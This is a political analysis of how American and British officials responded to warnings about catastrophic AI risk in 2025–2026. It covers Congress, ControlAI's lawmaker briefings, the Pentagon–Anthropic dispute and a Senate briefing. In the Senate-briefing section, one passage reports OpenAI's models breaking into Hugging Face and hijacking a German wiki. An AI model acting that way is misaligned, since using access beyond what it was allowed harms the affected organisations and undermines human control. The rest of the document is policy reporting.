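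### What members of Congress said

Republicans in Congress were less united. MS NOW, a cable news channel, asked some about Trump's remarks, and more than a dozen replied that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis said of the danger, "It's not a hoax." Representative Ralph Norman agreed, and Representative Jeff Van Drew said that lawmakers shouldn't be "cavalier". Senator John Kennedy described "The Terminator risk", in which AI systems become something like an independent species that no longer works for people.

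Kennedy described loss of control without using the term. The others are harder to classify, because a legislator can take "the risks posed by AI" seriously while thinking mainly of jobs or fraud. More than a dozen is also a small share of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, and those willing to contradict Trump to a reporter were probably not typical. The canvass shows that open disagreement with the president was possible on this subject, but not how common the belief was.

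Other Republicans thought the warnings were good for the companies' business. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, called the companies' appeals "rent-seeking", the pursuit of profit through political favours, and said the companies wanted government to lock in their market dominance. Senator Rick Scott said businesses that asked him for regulation when he was governor of Florida had really wanted less competition. Senator Ted Budd wondered whether the companies were creating demand for their own future security products.

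Cruz and Trump were both suspicious of regulation, but for incompatible economic reasons. Trump thought the regulation would ruin the companies and couldn't see why they wanted it, whereas Cruz thought they wanted it because it would entrench them. No single rule could both ruin and entrench the same company.

The suspicion about motives is partly reasonable. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that researchers without company ties are just as worried, and that the company heads were issuing the same warnings before they had companies. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the companies invented the danger, but a weaker answer to Cruz, since a company can sincerely fear AI and still prefer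 the version of a law that hurts its rivals.

Scott also argued that someone with a family shouldn't build a thing that will kill their family, so companies that believed their own warnings would stop. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Coxon did stop, leaving Anthropic after four months and giving up his equity. The usual suspicions about profit therefore hardly apply to him. Even so, the senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who bring extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

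By contrast, most Democrats who spoke up that week wanted Congress to address AI. Representative Johnny Olszewski wanted it to "act with urgency", Representative Joe Morelle called AI a top priority for the next Congress, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Greg Landsman thought regulation was "so straightforward" because even the industry wanted it. Landsman and Cruz each took the companies' requests for rules as support for his own party's position.

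Democrats also had reasons to worry about AI that had little to do with catastrophe. According to Rep. Min's office, Representative Yassamin Ansari used a House Oversight roundtable to raise AI's use in the war with Iran, its energy consumption and its effect on the climate. A minority party facing an election also gains by accusing the majority of doing nothing. The anonymous committee Democrat's remark is a useful check on the public mood, because saying "he's wrong" on the record that week would have been awkward.

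Republican leaders focused on the remedy. Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to, but that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. He also said that the catastrophe had been "created" 49 days before an election, and that by "hoax" Trump meant the idea that everyone would be dead in ten years. Tillis rejected the word "hoax" and disagreed with Johnson about the danger, but he held a similar view of the remedy. He thought that regulation should begin with the industry regulating itself.

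Some members had put their names to bills, which takes more commitment than a remark in a corridor. Roll Call describes one by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. Another, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require a "kill switch" in the most powerful models. Moran had responded to Coxon's warning by writing that "we need AI to flourish", so a member can support such a bill without being hostile to the industry. Neither bill had the votes to pass.

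### Fourteen statements by target

The table sorts the main American statements by what the speaker attacked. "In part" means that the speaker conceded something about the same target.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | J. D. Vance | Excessive regulation could cripple AI; hand-wringing won't win the future | Remedy | Adamson and Madhani |
| November 2025 | David Sacks | A $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" made Americans distrust AI | Messenger | Roytburg |
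| 2026, by September | Pete Hegseth | Effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric" serves to strong-arm the military | Messenger | Forlini |
| 2026, by September | Emil Michael | Effective altruism's ideology is "dangerous" | Messenger | Forlini |
| Early September 2026 | David Sacks | The alarm may be a "psyop" tied to the elections | Motive | Basu |
| 11 September 2026 (published) | Unnamed senior House Democrat | Coxon is wrong, and extreme predictions undermine credibility | Claim, messenger | Solender |
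| 14 September 2026 | Donald Trump | AI takeover is a "hoax"; AI needs only a strong president; Amodei is pretending to be an angel | Claim, remedy, motive, messenger | Stan; Sunil |
| Mid-September 2026 | Department of War | "Americanism, not effective altruism" | Messenger | Forlini |
| 15 September 2026 (published) | J. D. Vance | Americans shouldn't be scared; the companies' request is a "Trojan horse" | Claim (in part), motive | Sunil |
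| 15 September 2026 | Mike Johnson | Extinction warnings are overstated and timed for the election; a moratorium helps China | Claim, remedy, motive | Roll Call; Raw Story |
| 15 September 2026 | Thom Tillis | The danger is real, but the industry should regulate itself first | Remedy (in part) | Roll Call |
| 23 September 2026 (published) | Ted Cruz | The companies want government to lock in their dominance | Motive, remedy | Raw Story |
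| 23 September 2026 (published) | Rick Scott | Businesses that ask for regulation want less competition | Motive, remedy | Raw Story |
| 23 September 2026 (published) | Ted Budd | The companies may be creating demand for security products; China isn't slowing down | Motive, remedy | Raw Story |

Everyone in the table who attacked effective altruism by name belonged to the executive branch or, in Sacks's case, advised the president. The legislators who distrusted the source of the warnings were suspicious of companies instead. Cruz's objection would apply equally to a chief executive who had never heard of effective altruism, but not to a retired professor. The number of rows doesn't measure how common each view was, because reporters chose whom to ask and which words to print.

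### Briefings for British lawmakers

British lawmakers heard similar warnings under calmer conditions. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), had no contacts in Parliament when it started briefing lawmakers in late 2024. Its policy adviser, Leticia García Martínez, has published two accounts of the work.

García Martínez (2025) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 lawmakers from across the parties, roughly a third each from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures. Between 80% and 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI and had mostly used chatbots for small jobs such as help with a speech. One staff member thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". About one in three of the lawmakers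 agreed to back the campaign's statement publicly.

García Martínez gives a second account in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She counts 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, 14 of them for staff alone, and more than 100 lawmakers supporting the statement. Early on, staff and MPs had told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first few signatures were the hardest to get, but after 40 or 50, supporters started introducing their colleagues. This looks like a source cue, with lawmakers relying on other lawmakers they trusted, and it makes the later signatures weaker evidence of independent judgement than the early ones.

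ControlAI relied heavily on other people's authority. García Martínez writes that as a campaigner she lacked the credibility to assert that AI could cause extinction, so she opened by showing lawmakers the 2023 extinction statement and explaining who Hinton and Bengio were. Some lawmakers objected that company heads were hyping AI to attract investment, which is close to what the Republican senators said. She answered that independent scientists had given the same warning and that some employees had given up equity to speak out. Other lawmakers trusted company boards to stop anything dangerous, or despaired of controlling AI when governments couldn't even control social media. Neither effective altruism nor ControlAI's own funding appears in her list of common challenges.

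The signatures are limited evidence of what the lawmakers believe. The first sentence of the statement reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called extinction from AI a priority, which is true, so a lawmaker can sign it without sharing their view. In the second part, signers go further and assert that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". In the last part, they ask the government to keep its existing promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. A backbencher could sign at little risk, because ministers would have to do the regulating.

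Both accounts also come from an advocate describing her own work. The signatures are public, so anyone can check the total, but only ControlAI knows how many people declined and what they said. García Martínez admits that parliamentarians are polite and won't tell a visitor that the idea is stupid, so she treats signatures and introductions as better signs than praise. Lawmakers who accept a 45-minute briefing on AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email.

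An assessment that lgonza co-wrote for the effective altruism forum counted 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster. It reported that about 48.5% of the lawmakers who had a meeting and were not already supporters went on to sign. The assessment isn't independent, because both writers belong to a community that ControlAI staff helped to found and they used ControlAI's figures, as they disclose. If that rate applies to all of the roughly 160 meetings, about 78 lawmakers signed after a meeting and nearly 50 signed by some other route. Fortune (2026) also reported more than 125 supporters that July, when Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading the campaign.

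British ministers have accepted the claim without adopting the remedy. In February 2025, the same month as Vance's speech in Paris, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told a security conference in Munich that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". A year later, ControlAI was still asking his government to deliver the regulation it had promised. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI drew up, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* points out that bills from individual members very rarely become law. Ministers also hear mostly from industry. In meetings about AI held by ministers in the department responsible for it, lgonza's post counts nearly nine industry voices for every one from outside industry.

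Many British lawmakers were willing to sign a warning of "extinction" when a campaigner brought it to them with the backing of eminent scientists. This is evidence against the idea that politicians everywhere find the claim too strange to endorse. It doesn't show whether the messenger mattered, because ControlAI cited the same scientists to nearly everyone, and nobody compared the result with a briefing that left them out.

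### What a stated reason is worth

The reason an official gives in public is evidence of what that official is willing to defend and expects an audience to accept. It can also be sincere, but no one can tell from the words alone. Forlini reads the attacks on effective altruism as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation, and sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil. An official who privately objected only to the cost of regulation would have good reason to talk about effective altruists' concern for shrimp instead, because few voters have views on compliance costs.

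The statements by Tillis, Norman and Kennedy deserve some extra weight because they contradicted a president of their own party, which Republicans rarely do lightly. But Tillis was retiring, and Senator Kevin Cramer told MS NOW that Trump's position was "the least popular position in America", so disagreeing with him may have had political benefits too. Hawley's bill is better evidence than any of the quotations, because he asked for a specific government programme to test for loss of control and had to persuade colleagues to support it.

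Attacks on a messenger are especially hard to interpret, because an official may distrust the messenger because they already doubt the warning. Suppose an official thinks a stranger is equally likely to be a careful analyst or an alarmist. The careful analyst would warn 80% of the time if the risk were real and 5% of the time if it weren't. The alarmist would warn 95% of the time if it were real and 90% of the time if it weren't. An official who put the risk at 1% before hearing the stranger's warning should now be 94% sure that the stranger is an alarmist, since if the risk probably isn't real, a careful analyst probably wouldn't have warned of it. An official who put the risk at 50% should be only 69% sure after hearing the same warning.

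The anonymous Democrat who said that extreme predictions undermine credibility was reasoning in roughly this way. This reasoning isn't stupid or prejudiced against a group. But it means that an official who dismisses people as cranks for warning about AI may have started from a view about AI, not about them. Sending a more respectable person with the same warning might then achieve little except to make that person look like a crank too.

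### Which hostility came first

The administration's public objection to regulation came first. Vance objected in February 2025, while allowing that some safety concerns were legitimate. Sacks attacked the movement in November 2025, and Trump's flat denial of an AI takeover came ten months later. Basu says Trump favoured fast AI development from the start, so he too seems to have opposed regulation before he used the word "hoax".

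The case against the movement was available before any of this. Weiss-Blatt had published her account of the funding by December 2023, when Trump was out of office, and Sacks could have used it at any time after that. Officials may also have held their opinions for years before a reporter asked about them. Because the statements come from three people, Vance, Sacks and Trump, their order does not show how one person's views changed. Sacks might have disbelieved the claim long before he attacked its funders.

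We can learn a little more from the timing of the attacks. They multiplied in September 2026, within days of Coxon's resignation and the company heads' call for a slowdown. Effective altruism's donors, philosophy and concern for shrimp were not new, but people were now demanding a costly policy and the public was listening. The timing is better explained by officials objecting to the remedy or protecting an interest than by their having just learned who funds AI safety research. Some of the increase is due to the news, since politicians comment on AI when everyone else is talking about it.

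The clearest case is the memo, which its author drafted with Trump in mind, according to Curi and Caputo. It started circulating about a week after Trump had called the warnings a hoax, so it came too late to be the reason he rejected them, though it may have affected his opinion of effective altruists.

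## Government action against organisations linked to effective altruism

Turning away free staff, blocking an appointment or cancelling a contract is better evidence of what officials object to than a social media post attacking effective altruism, because these acts require officials to give up much more than a post does. If officials were punishing ties to the movement, the organisations with the closest ties should have lost the most. Between 2023 and 2026 officials had at least five well-publicised chances to punish such ties. They imposed a heavy penalty only once, on Anthropic, in a dispute over how the military could use its models.

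### Horizon fellows in Senate offices

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays technology specialists to work temporarily in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, which a 1970 law allows non-profits to do. In October 2023 Politico reported, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Open Philanthropy had in effect created Horizon the year before and had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators leading on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to have a licence to work on advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

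Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of Congress's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He asked people to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC placing foreign-policy experts in Congress through a friendly foundation. Both objections would apply equally to fellows paid by an oil company.

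Others objected to the funder's beliefs, so better disclosure would not have satisfied them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that this focus would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, in which Open Philanthropy or its main donor had put money.

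Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for their views on AI risk or steer fellows to particular offices. But Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". Open Philanthropy also wrote there that the programme valued ideological diversity, so the document doesn't prove that anyone tested applicants' beliefs, but the funder was evidently interested in the subject from the start. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied any financial motive, and Dustin Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. Those are fair answers to an accusation of greed, but they don't answer Skaggs, because people can want a policy very badly without making money from it.

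Congress seems to have taken no action. Heinrich's office said that its fellow always worked under senior staff, and the Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow full-time. About two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as others at the White House and the departments of Defense and Commerce. These counts are probably cumulative, so they don't show how many fellows were serving at once, but Republican offices were not avoiding Horizon's programme. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also recruited Horizon fellows.

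One of them belonged to Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, who in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best AI chips. Many effective altruists and many national-security hawks favour restricting China's access to such chips. Banks's office didn't tell the Washington Examiner whether the fellow had worked on the bill. If the fellow did, Banks got free expert help with something he presumably already wanted.

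### The House letter about RAND

On 14 December 2023, Democrats and Republicans on the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency setting up the US AI Safety Institute. They complained about a lack of transparency in NIST's plans to award research grants, for which it had not announced a competition. They also doubted the quality of AI safety research by outside groups, which they said often "hide behind secrecy", according to Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*.

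Politico identified the intended partner as RAND and noted the think tank's links to effective altruism. The lawmakers had not named a recipient, but they had cited a RAND report on AI and biological risks as an example of work that had failed peer review. Politico later updated its story with RAND's reply that the committee had misrepresented it.

RAND had substantial ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy had given it more than $15 million that spring for work on AI and biosecurity, to spend as its chief executive, Jason Matheny, saw fit. Matheny was prominent among effective altruists and had just joined the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic. The complaint about secrecy also had some basis. In April 2023 a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, emailed a policy network a detailed proposal for licensing AI and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. He said he had shown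 it to about 40 congressional staff. RAND told Politico that the document wasn't final.

However, the committee does not seem to have been trying to keep effective altruists out. It had called Matheny as a witness that June (House Science Committee, 2023) and had a Horizon fellow on its own staff. In February 2024, three signers of the letter to NIST (Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren) asked for more money for the same institute (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). They apparently wanted the government to work on AI safety and to award the grants through open competition, which a legislator could ask for no matter who was going to get the money.

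### Paul Christiano's appointment

The clearest early objection to the movement's beliefs came from civil servants. In March 2024 the technology site VentureBeat, citing unnamed sources, reported that some NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the AI Safety Institute. Christiano had helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback while at OpenAI, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, which received a grant from Open Philanthropy. The staff reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

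Their objection had no visible effect. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, named Christiano head of AI safety at the institute that April. It is hard to judge how much the story matters, because nobody outside NIST could tell whether a handful of people were upset or a whole laboratory. But Christiano was clearly qualified, so if the sources described the complaint fairly, it was about his beliefs and associates.

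### Cruz and the Centre for the Governance of AI

In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, asked Attorney General Merrick Garland to investigate the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit. GovAI is linked to effective altruism through its origins at the Oxford institute that Nick Bostrom directed and its grants from Open Philanthropy. Cruz's stated reason was that GovAI had lobbied in Washington without registering as a foreign agent (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, 2024).

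Cruz did not mention effective altruism or Open Philanthropy in the six-page letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He wrote that GovAI "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy", because it listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. He associated AI safety with European regulation and with censorship, and he warned that following Europe would put the United States behind China. This was an odd description of GovAI, which was about to co-host a conference on the severe risks of the most advanced models. Bankman-Fried had been convicted a year earlier, and there was already plenty of material for a critic who wanted to use effective altruism against GovAI. Cruz either didn't know of the connection or didn't think it important enough to mention.

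The registration law applies to any foreign group doing political work in the United States. Cruz argued that the law's exemption for academic work doesn't cover an organisation that also advocates policies. GovAI told Reuters it was aware of the request. Garland left office two months later, and no inquiry has become public.

By September 2026, when Cruz accused AI companies of rent-seeking, the people asking for regulation were from American businesses rather than foreign non-profits. He criticised them on different grounds but opposed regulation both times. That is roughly what one would expect from an official who objected more to regulation than to the people proposing it.

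### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had a good relationship with the military for about two years. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, under Hegseth, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

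Anthropic's ties to effective altruism were public knowledge for most of that time, and the vetters could have found them easily. Politico reported in 2023 that Daniela Amodei's husband was Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, and that another senior Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's four-person board.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei argued in emails to Emil Michael that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible. Neither argument depends on believing that AI could take over.

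At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

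The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called it a "radical left, woke company", but he didn't mention effective altruism. Hegseth did about an hour later, in the post where he complained about "sanctimonious rhetoric", and he also used the pun "defective altruism". He barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. In the post he demanded unrestricted access to the models for every lawful purpose, but he didn't ask the company to cut its ties with anyone.

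Michael made the formal case in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during operations, that it had wanted a role in approving those operations, that it had become hostile in the press, and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. The grounds that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes from the memorandum don't include effective altruism.

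### Two courts on the motive

Anthropic challenged the designations under two laws in two courts, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. She didn't believe that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had just threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, and on the morning after the formal designation Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract to say "we are very close here". She quoted Hegseth's remark about effective altruism as part of the evidence that he was punishing the company for its rhetoric and ideology.

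Michael announced that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the case under the second law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent authorised uses.

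According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting regulation. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the law at deception, not at a supplier that states its restrictions openly. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it.

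The government's lawyers said that Amodei had argued for AI safety for years, and that officials acted only when Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions. Lin replied that the restrictions had also been in place for two years, and that officials first spoke of a supply chain risk after the dispute reached the newspapers. Whoever is right, Anthropic's ties to effective altruism were older than the dispute, so they can't explain why the Pentagon gave the company a large contract in July 2025 and tried to cut it off seven months later.

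The ties may help explain the harsh penalty. Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from another company. If it had only been tired of negotiating, it could have done just that. Forbidding every military contractor to deal with Anthropic suggests anger, and Hegseth's post suggests that contempt for the company's philosophy was part of it. Contempt for its politics probably also played a part, since Trump twice called the company "radical left" while accusing it of trying to strong-arm the Pentagon and endangering troops. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei said the reasons were that Anthropic had not supported Trump, had supported regulation and had kept its restrictions.

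OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, although Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's main funder, had once given it a large grant. The old grant evidently didn't disqualify OpenAI as a supplier. But OpenAI's connection to the movement was weaker by 2026, so the two companies differed in more than their willingness to sign.

### Ties and penalties compared

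| Case | Tie to effective altruism | Ground that officials gave | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellows, 2023 | Open Philanthropy started and funded the programme | None; the critics were outside government | Placements continued |
| RAND, 2023 | Open Philanthropy grants; chief executive prominent in the movement | No open competition; poor research | A critical letter |
| Paul Christiano, 2024 | Open Philanthropy grant to his research centre; reported association with the movement | His beliefs would compromise the institute (reported, from staff) | He got the post |
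| GovAI, 2024 | Open Philanthropy grants; origins in Bostrom's institute | Unregistered foreign lobbying | No known inquiry |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Early investors and staff; family ties | Refusal of a contract term; loss of trust | Government-wide ban, which one court overturned; exclusion from Pentagon work, which another upheld |

Anthropic lost the most, although its ties to effective altruism had been loosening for years, while Horizon, which owed its existence to Open Philanthropy, lost nothing. One would not expect this if officials were penalising such ties in themselves. Officials also did not act against Open Philanthropy itself in any of the five cases.

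However, these are only five cases, and all of them are ones that reporters noticed. An office that quietly discards a Horizon fellow's application leaves no record. The first four cases also predate Trump's return to office, so they are weak evidence of what his officials would have done. The best evidence of that is the July 2025 contract, which Trump's Pentagon awarded to a company with well-known ties to effective altruism.

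### Disowning the label

Anthropic had already tried to distance itself from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that "I don't identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps to write the principles that guide Claude, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Curi and Caputo, who quote both, add that Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he isn't a member. Hegseth still used the label against the company, and it was also used against the company in the memo that circulated in the White House that September.

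The denials probably persuaded few people who were already suspicious. They were weak evidence, because a company would deny belonging to the movement whether it had really left or just found the association embarrassing. Nor could interviews change the facts about the early investors and the family connection. The attacks might have been worse without the denials, but no similar company kept the label, so there is no comparison to test this.

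Horizon comes closest, and it took a different approach. Its largest known backer, Moskovitz, has publicly identified with effective altruism, according to the Washington Examiner. Horizon usually tells critics that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows hold a wide range of views and that the host offices direct their work. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments about AI. A suspicious senator can check these claims, and hosting a fellow also provides the senator's office with a free member of staff.

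In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and briefed senior officials across several agencies. Its relations with the government improved for a while as a result, although Amodei's beliefs and friends had not changed since February. On 17 April he had what the company called productive discussions at the White House, and Curi and Caputo recall that some in the administration set aside their complaints.

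According to news reports that Lin cites, the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency were starting to deploy it. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, which was defending its designation of Anthropic in two courts at the time.

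## How officials received Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who spent decades developing the neural networks behind modern AI, have both told governments that people could lose control of it. Officials have generally treated the two men with more respect than they show effective altruists, but have seldom adopted the binding rules they wanted. This suggests that distrust of effective altruists is not the main obstacle.

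A good reception can mean that officials met Hinton and Bengio (access), spoke well of them (respect), accepted that the danger was real (agreement) or changed a law or programme (policy result). Officials can grant access and respect without committing to anything.

### Hinton after Google

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Fortune (2023) reported that he said requests to talk had arrived every two minutes since then, and that he planned to share his views with Bernie Sanders, Elon Musk and the White House. EA-linked groups had access through staff, and within months Horizon fellows were working for the senators who led on AI.

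In October 2024 Hinton and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, as Fortune (2024) reported. The prize raised Hinton's standing without changing his warning, so officials' response afterward is a rough test of how much standing matters. Over the next four months American policy moved away from his position, as Trump revoked Biden's order and Vance spoke in Paris. The election explains this better than anything about Hinton, but the prize evidently did not make the new administration hesitate.

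Hinton's prestige may also have been the wrong kind to persuade officials. He puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20%. He knows far more than any senator about how neural networks learn, but his estimate is a judgement about the future that no experiment directly supports. An official could admire his scientific work and reasonably give the estimate much less weight.

Hinton said in 2024 that people in Downing Street had asked for his advice and that he had recommended a universal basic income, because he expected AI to destroy many jobs. No British government has introduced one.

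### The Senate briefing of September 2026

On 16 September, two days after Trump called fears of AI a hoax, Sanders convened a private briefing on the subject for senators of both parties. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) lists the speakers as Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. In his invitation, Sanders cited Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic and called the speakers some of the world's leading experts.

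Sanders also wanted senators to discuss a recent incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same models then hijacked a German wiki for two months, according to Stan's (2026) *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. She points out that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

The three speakers had very different ties to effective altruism. Hinton had few. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy helped fund its first research grants in 2015. Cotra had the closest ties. She helped start an effective altruism group as a student at Berkeley, then worked for GiveWell and Open Philanthropy for most of a decade. She later moved to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and that began as part of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center.

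The briefing therefore put an eminent scientist and a longstanding effective altruist in front of the same senators. It is a weak test of whether senators discount warnings from effective altruists, because they may not have known that Cotra was one. Curi and Stan both introduced her as an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and neither mentioned her background. A senator who had read the coverage would have had no reason to connect her with effective altruism.

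Sanders, who hosted the talk, was a much more obvious cue. On 3 September he had announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently and renewed his demand for a pause on advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. A Republican who came to hear Hinton would have known what Sanders wanted to do about the problem, and might have discounted the talk because of Sanders himself or because of his proposals.

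Because the briefing was private, it is hard to know which senators came or what the Republicans among them thought of it. Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, reports that Tegmark thought concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington. Tegmark was also arguing for an "FDA for AI", modelled on the American drug regulator, so he had a reason to sound hopeful.

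### What happened after the briefing

Senator John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican who had talked about "the Terminator risk", tried that evening to pass a bill requiring AI companies to have a kill switch. He asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill at once if nobody objects. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. Touchberry (2026) had reported the result in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* by about 7.20 p.m., little more than two hours after the briefing was due to end.

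Kennedy's assessment is better evidence of what other senators thought than one senator's objection. He said there was "no appetite in my caucus" to do anything, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Paul told reporters that it would be crazy to regulate a whole industry on the Senate floor in one day, and that the Senate should first hear from people in the industry. He also asked whether every search engine would need a shutdown switch.

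In these remarks, Paul objected to the remedy and to how Kennedy was trying to pass it. He didn't call the danger imaginary or mention Hinton or effective altruism. He did want to hear from industry, the one group missing from Sanders's list of speakers, but he would probably have blocked the bill whoever had spoken that afternoon.

The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) reports that Hinton told CNN that week that a kill switch would not hold up in the long run. His estimate of 10 to 20% had been cited on the Senate floor, according to the same article. A senator could therefore use Hinton's estimate to support a policy that Hinton thought inadequate.

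Even a tiny probability of human extinction would justify a burdensome remedy, so anyone who believed Hinton's 10% estimate ought to accept almost any remedy that would work. But if a pause had only a 1% chance of preventing the catastrophe, the probability needed to justify it would be a hundred times higher than for a remedy certain to work. An official who accepts Hinton's estimate can still vote no by arguing that China would carry on regardless, which was roughly Speaker Johnson's argument.

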